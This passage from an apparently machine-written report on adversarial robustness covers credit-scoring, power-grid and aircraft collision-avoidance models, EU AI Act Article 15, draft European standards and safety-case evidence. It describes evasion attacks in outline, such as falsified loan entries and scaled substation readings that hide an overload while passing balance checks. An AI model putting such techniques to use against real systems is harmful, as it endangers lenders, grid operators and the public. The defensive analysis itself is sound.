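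The estimate is likely too high if researchers publish mainly successful attacks, or if the matching studies let the attacker break rules that a real grid would enforce. It is likely too low if those studies used an attack poorly suited to the model, such as gradient estimation on trees. Each step is weighted as a whole, however many papers it contains, so a step with one paper can outweigh a step with fifty. A single exact match replaces everything else, even if it comes from a weak experiment or from an error by the language model that extracted the records.

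None of this matters much when feasibility or impact decides the ranking. If an attacker can't influence the input at all, the score is practically zero whatever the success rate. Errors that affect all attacks equally also don't change their order. The ranking becomes unreliable when one attack's success rate comes from exact matches and another's comes from distant ones. An owner could see this if FRAME printed the range of plausible scores and how far it had to relax its criteria.

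Shapira and colleagues also use published results to estimate what a defence would achieve. In their example of a system that scores product reviews, they assume adversarial retraining and multiply the scores of two evasion attacks by 0.3, the success rate reported after retraining. The higher score falls from 5.984 to 1.795, and the two attacks drop from the top of the list to fourth and fifth place. But the original score already includes a success rate, so multiplying by the new rate counts success twice. If retraining lowers the rate from 60% to 30%, a score of 6 should fall to 3, but FRAME's rule gives 1.8. The rule also assumes that retraining would work as well on this system as in the published studies.

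Three experts rated FRAME's accuracy 9 out of 10 on average across six working systems, and the people who run those systems agreed with its rankings. But the experts had seen the rankings before they rated them, and the evaluation included no attacks, so it can't show whether the estimated success rates were right.

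## What laws and safety standards ask for, and what evidence can answer

Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act will soon require companies that sell high-risk AI systems to protect them against adversarial examples, even if no one has ever attacked that kind of model. Technical standards should explain how to comply, but the two most relevant European ones were still being prepared in mid-2026.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

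The European Commission's published text of Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 4 covers errors and faults, such as a drifting sensor. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" against these, and providers may use redundancy to achieve this, including backup or fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. It names adversarial examples and requires, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks.

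This wording is not limited to images, but it sets no norm, perturbation budget or pass mark. Paragraph 2 leaves measurement to benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage. Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, and Article 13 of the Act requires the instructions to state the tested level of robustness and cybersecurity. Neither article specifies which attacks to test, so what a bank learns about a scoring model's robustness will depend on the provider's choice.

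The wording of paragraphs 4 and 5 fits tables and controllers awkwardly. Paragraph 5 refers to attacks by unauthorised third parties. A borrower who invents an income is authorised to fill in the form, so a lawyer could argue that the paragraph doesn't cover the most obvious attack on a lending model. In paragraph 4, the sentence on feedback loops applies only to systems that keep learning after sale. It leaves out a controller with fixed weights, even though the controller's actions determine its next input. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, interprets robustness and cybersecurity as resilience against disruptions of performance, which would cover both cases in spirit.

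Article 15 was to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it, mainly because standards and national authorities weren't ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Older systems come under the Act only if their design changes significantly. For example, a private lender that put a scoring model into service in November 2027 would not have to meet Article 15 for that model unless its design changed significantly. But older systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

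The table shows where some typical models stand.

| Model | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Credit scoring for consumer loans and mortgages | High-risk, from December 2027 |
| Intrusion detector for a power grid's communication network | Not high-risk |
| Anomaly detector that supports decisions on load distribution or shutdown | High-risk, from December 2027 |
| Forecast of electricity demand | Not high-risk |
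| Collision avoidance for aircraft | Covered through aviation rules |

The first row comes from the European Commission's page of examples *Essential Services*, and the next three come from its page *Critical Infrastructure*. The intrusion detector is excluded even though attackers try to evade such models every day, because *Recital 55* of the Act says that a component used solely for cybersecurity doesn't count as a safety component. The line is also hard to draw for grids. In the Commission's examples, an anomaly detector can fall on either side, depending on whether it supports critical functions or only gives an operator something to check. A system that forecasts grid imbalances is also excluded, although the Commission accepts that its errors can affect the grid's stability.

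Providers of credit and grid models check their own compliance. Outside bodies assess some other systems, and the European Union's new list of codes for those bodies has separate codes for structured data, signals and audio, text, images and video, and systems that learn from their environment. The list has no code for graphs, so graph models would presumably fall under structured data.

In the aircraft case, EU aviation law governs the system. Since July 2026, that law has required the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes rules on AI safety components. Article 15 is one of those requirements, but the Commission only has to take it into account, so it could set a different test.

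### The draft European standards

A company that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The draft standard for paragraph 5 is *prEN 18282* (2026), by CEN and CENELEC, which write most European standards. A public enquiry on the draft closed on 15 July 2026, according to DIN (2026), the German standards body.

The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. The only example it gives is a noise pattern that misleads image recognition. This definition would not cover a fraudster who raises a payment from $200 to $2,000 and still gets it past a detector, because the change is not small. The draft defines model evasion more broadly, as any attack that alters correct behaviour on specific inputs, with no limit on the size of the change. An assessor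 of a tabular model should use the definition of model evasion.

The draft has separate clauses on choosing relevant attacks, designing tests, stating what the attacker knows, and setting acceptance criteria. These are the right topics to cover for any type of input. According to its introduction, techniques are not equally mature for all systems. Where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", a provider can use alternative measures and justify them in the technical documentation.

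That exception will probably matter more for some models than others. A lender can hardly argue that testing is impractical, because attacks that respect feasibility constraints have public code and a public benchmark on loan data. The operator of a graph model for a power grid has a better case for the exception, because the standard graph benchmarks include no power grids.

Standards work on robustness in the sense of paragraph 4 is further behind. The comment period for a combined draft on accuracy and robustness closed on 6 January 2026, according to ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2* (2025), the Serbian version. On 4 August 2026, DIN opened a project for a separate part on robustness, listed in its *AI trustworthiness framework* entry, and another for accuracy. The drafters have apparently split the document in two. The new projects opened just under 16 months before the first high-risk rules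 apply.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that an AI standard can skip its final vote if the enquiry goes well. Comments from the enquiry then go into the next version. If the cybersecurity draft skips that vote, an objection to its image-based definition may not change the first published edition.

### Other standards and guidance

ISO/IEC 24029-2 is the closest match to the verification work on controllers. It explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove that a neural network is robust. CEN and CENELEC's draft, *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, would adopt it unchanged for Europe. The standard's scope does not specify a type of input, so in principle it suits a network that reads five numbers as well as one that reads a photograph. The small network is much easier to verify over a wide region of inputs, however.

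The standard's title and scope are limited to neural networks, which excludes the tree ensembles many lenders use. The same is true of the companion draft on statistical methods, DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3* (2026). Statistical methods also provide little evidence about the worst input an attacker could find.

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which extends the road-vehicle industry's existing safety standards to AI components in general. Zhang and Li describe image-processing networks as the most widely used kind in fully autonomous cars, so evidence under ISO/PAS 8800 will probably concern cameras more often than the few numbers a cruise controller reads.

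EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, issued the second version of its guidance on machine learning in 2024. Its sample applications include both camera-based landing guidance and predicting climb and descent rates from numerical inputs. SAE and EUROCAE, two industry bodies that write aviation standards, began work in 2019 on a joint process standard called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. They planned a first edition for models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed afterwards. This scope includes the ACAS Xu networks, because engineers trained them to reproduce a table, but excludes controllers that learned by trial and error.

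NIST's voluntary taxonomy, AI 100-2, sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. It discusses several types of data and covers images most fully. An assessor can use it to write a threat model for tables, graphs or control inputs, but it doesn't set a pass-or-fail test for models.

### Research mapped to IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, and the car industry's ISO 26262 is adapted from it. IEC 61508 grades systems by four safety integrity levels and highly recommends formal methods for the upper ones. But it doesn't recommend AI techniques, so Zhang and Li consider the edition they used inapplicable to neural networks as it stands. They instead asked which of the standard's desired properties the research could support.

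The table gives the number of papers they list for each property and development phase, among the 83 they reviewed from 2011 to 2018. A dash means that the property doesn't belong to that phase in their mapping.

| Property | Architecture design | Module testing | Integration with hardware | Software verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Correctness | 1 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
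| Repeatability | – | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Precisely defined test configuration | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Freedom from built-in faults | 10 | – | – | – |
| Understandability | 31 | – | – | – |
| Verifiable and testable design | 2 | – | – | – |
| Fault tolerance | 5 | – | – | – |
| Defence against common-cause failure | 0 | – | – | – |

Eight of the 19 combinations have no study. Two properties, a precisely defined test configuration and defence against common-cause failure, have no study in any phase. The gap for test configuration is partly due to how the papers were selected, since Zhang and Li note that the precision of test procedures was outside the scope of the papers they chose.

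The second, more serious gap concerns common-cause failures, in which one event disables several components at once. Engineers often run two or more similar networks as backups for one another, but a faulty sensor or an adversarial example can mislead all of them in the same way. An adversarial example made for one model often fools others.

Most of the ten papers on built-in faults deal with adversarial examples. Zhang and Li warn that a network that resists these can still have other faults, such as a poor response to ordinary signal noise. They also looked for safety research on power grids and found none. The work they found on neural networks in grids mostly concerned economic problems, such as predicting energy use, which the Commission now places outside the high-risk category.

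The map covers research only up to 2018, and newer guidance has not replaced it. ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI in safety functions, TR 5469, in 2024, but it contains advice for engineers and no count of studies. Researchers have since begun to fill some of the map's empty cells. In the 2026 verification competition, Ladner and colleagues checked every counterexample with fixed versions of the software that runs the networks, and published the evaluation platform so that others can repeat the tests on their own servers. This test configuration is precisely defined and repeatable for software verification, but it doesn't cover integration with the hardware of a real aircraft or plant.

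### Claims and evidence for three models

A safety case has to break the claim that a system is acceptably safe into smaller claims that evidence can support. The table lists such claims for a credit classifier, a graph model that warns a grid operator of overloaded lines, and a collision-avoidance network. The list is not exhaustive and omits claims unrelated to inputs, such as the security of the training data.

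| Model | Claim | Best available method | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | The list of changeable fields and feasibility constraints is complete | Rules from lending experts, tested on past applications | Partial |
| Credit | No possible false entry leads to a wrong approval | Attacks that respect the constraints | Can refute the claim, not prove it |
| Credit | Few false entries get through to a loan | Document checks on a random sample | Good, for current behaviour |
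| Grid | Warnings are right after the loss of any one line | Comparison with a physical calculation for each line | Strong, at the demand levels tested |
| Grid | Small sensor errors can't hide an overload | Verification | Shown for power-flow networks, not for graph models |
| Grid | Coordinated false readings can't hide an overload | None | Unsupported |
| Aircraft | The network never gives forbidden advice in a stated region | Verification with margins for sensor error | Strong |
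| Aircraft | The advice matches the original table | Check of every table entry | Strong, but only at those points |
| Aircraft | A series of advisories keeps the aircraft apart | Simulation | Statistical |
| Aircraft | The intruder's reported position is true | None that tests only the network | Unsupported |

#### The credit classifier

A constraint that rejects a genuine past application is too strict, but past applications cannot reveal a missing constraint, because they would all pass without it. A missing constraint may make the attack waste effort on impossible rows. Wrongly marking a field as fixed is worse, because the test then omits attacks that applicants could carry out.

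Only the claim about wrong approvals remains unsupported. A failed attack can't establish it, and no public proof covers every possible row for a realistic lending model. Even a successful attack is hard to interpret, because distinguishing an applicant who repaid a debt from one who hid it requires documents.

Document checks therefore give the strongest evidence in this case, and they require no knowledge of the model. If a lender checks 300 randomly chosen loans and finds no false entries, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its loans contain one. But this estimate applies only to applicants' current behavior, and the rate could be far higher next month if someone publishes a trick that works.

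An intrusion detector needs the same three claims, but testers can't check network traffic against a document such as a payslip, so they replay the altered traffic to see whether the attack still works.

#### The grid model

A grid with 1,000 lines has 1,000 possible single failures and 499,500 possible pairs. If a conventional program takes a hundredth of a second to calculate the power flows in one case, it can cover all the single failures in ten seconds and all the pairs in 83 minutes. An evaluator can then check the graph model's warnings against every result. This comparison is much better evidence than a robustness certificate for links, because the right warning often changes when a line fails.

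It is harder to verify a model against false readings. Suppose a substation receives 100 megawatts and sends out 60 on one line and 40 on another, and the first line can safely carry only 55. An attacker who lowers all three readings by 10% reports 90 coming in and 54 and 36 going out. The figures still balance, but they no longer show the overload. To verify the model against this attack, an evaluator would need a limit on how many sensors the attacker controls and how far off each reading can be. Without such a limit, no model that relies on those readings can pass.

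A conventional program would fail the same way if it read the same sensors. The safety case should therefore compare the graph model with the system it replaces and show that the model adds no new weakness. That comparison is feasible today for small, uncoordinated errors, but the public evidence for graph models is missing.

#### The collision-avoidance network

This is the best supported of the three. Its weak points, including rounding, are at the limits of what the proofs cover. Ladner and colleagues tightened the competition's checks on counterexamples in 2026, but they acknowledge that results in borderline cases can still depend on exactly how a computer runs the network.

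An engineer can allow for rounding error by proving that the property holds with a margin. Suppose rounding can shift each of the network's scores by at most 0.0001. If a proof shows that "clear of conflict" always scores at least 0.001 worse than some other advisory, rounding can change that gap by at most 0.0002, so the flight computer will never select "clear of conflict".

Evidence about series of advisories comes from simulation. Zhang and Li cite a 2016 study in which a neural network performed as correctly as the lookup table it replaced. A million simulated encounters without a collision would show with 95% confidence that the collision rate is below three in a million, if real encounters resemble the simulated ones. An attacker who sends false positions creates encounters unlike the simulated ones, so the last claim in the table needs evidence from outside the network, such as readings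 from a second sensor that the attacker can't influence.

### Access limits, monitoring and fallback controls

Many security engineers would say that other safeguards can make up for an unsupported claim, and the law partly allows this. Article 15 of the AI Act allows backup and fail-safe plans as a route to robustness, and the draft cybersecurity standard allows justified alternatives. According to Recital 77, a system that meets the essential requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on digital products, should also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The AI Act's requirements on accuracy and robustness still apply.

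The argument is simplest when an assessor assumes that any attacker who reaches the model will succeed. Suppose access controls on a grid's sensor network stop 99% of attempts, and monitoring catches 95% of the rest. Then one attempt in 2,000 succeeds (0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005), and the assessor needs no evidence of robustness to reach that figure. A lender has no such access control because anyone may apply for a loan, so with the same monitoring, one attempt in 20 succeeds.

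| Situation | Attempts that reach the model | Attempts that monitoring misses | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, ordinary attacker | 1% | 5% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Grid, attacker who also deceives the monitoring | 1% | 100% | 1 in 100 |
| Lender, ordinary applicant | 100% | 5% | 1 in 20 |

The figures are invented, but they show where the argument fails. Access limits help only if the input comes from equipment the operator controls. Systems that process loan forms, network traffic or radio signals from other aircraft are designed to accept input from outside.

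Monitoring can detect an attack only if the attack causes the inconsistency it checks for. The scaled substation readings pass a power-balance check, and the tank's slowly growing sensor error barely affected its alarm. The second row of the table applies whenever an attacker can avoid detection in a similar way. An assessor should therefore test the monitoring with adaptive attacks too, rather than rely on its detection rate for ordinary faults.

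A fallback must also be safe. A lender can refer an application to a loan officer and a car can slow down, but an aircraft on a collision course has no equivalent, since giving no advice may be the most dangerous output. And an attacker may want to trigger the fallback. Someone who can make a lender's system refer 1,000 honest applications a day to loan officers can overwhelm them without getting a false application approved.

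A fallback's failures have to be independent of the main model's. If each misses 10% of attacks independently, 1% get past both, but if the same attacks fool both, 10% still get through. Using different sensors for the fallback is the most reliable way to avoid shared failures, and a non-neural method is usually better than a second network trained on the same data.

If a system must use two networks, verification may help. Ladner and colleagues describe a new version of the competition's specification format that, unlike the old one, can express properties of several networks at once. A tool could then search a whole region of inputs for one on which both the main network and its backup give forbidden advice. Finding none would be evidence against common-cause failure, a problem on which Zhang and Li found no studies up to 2018.
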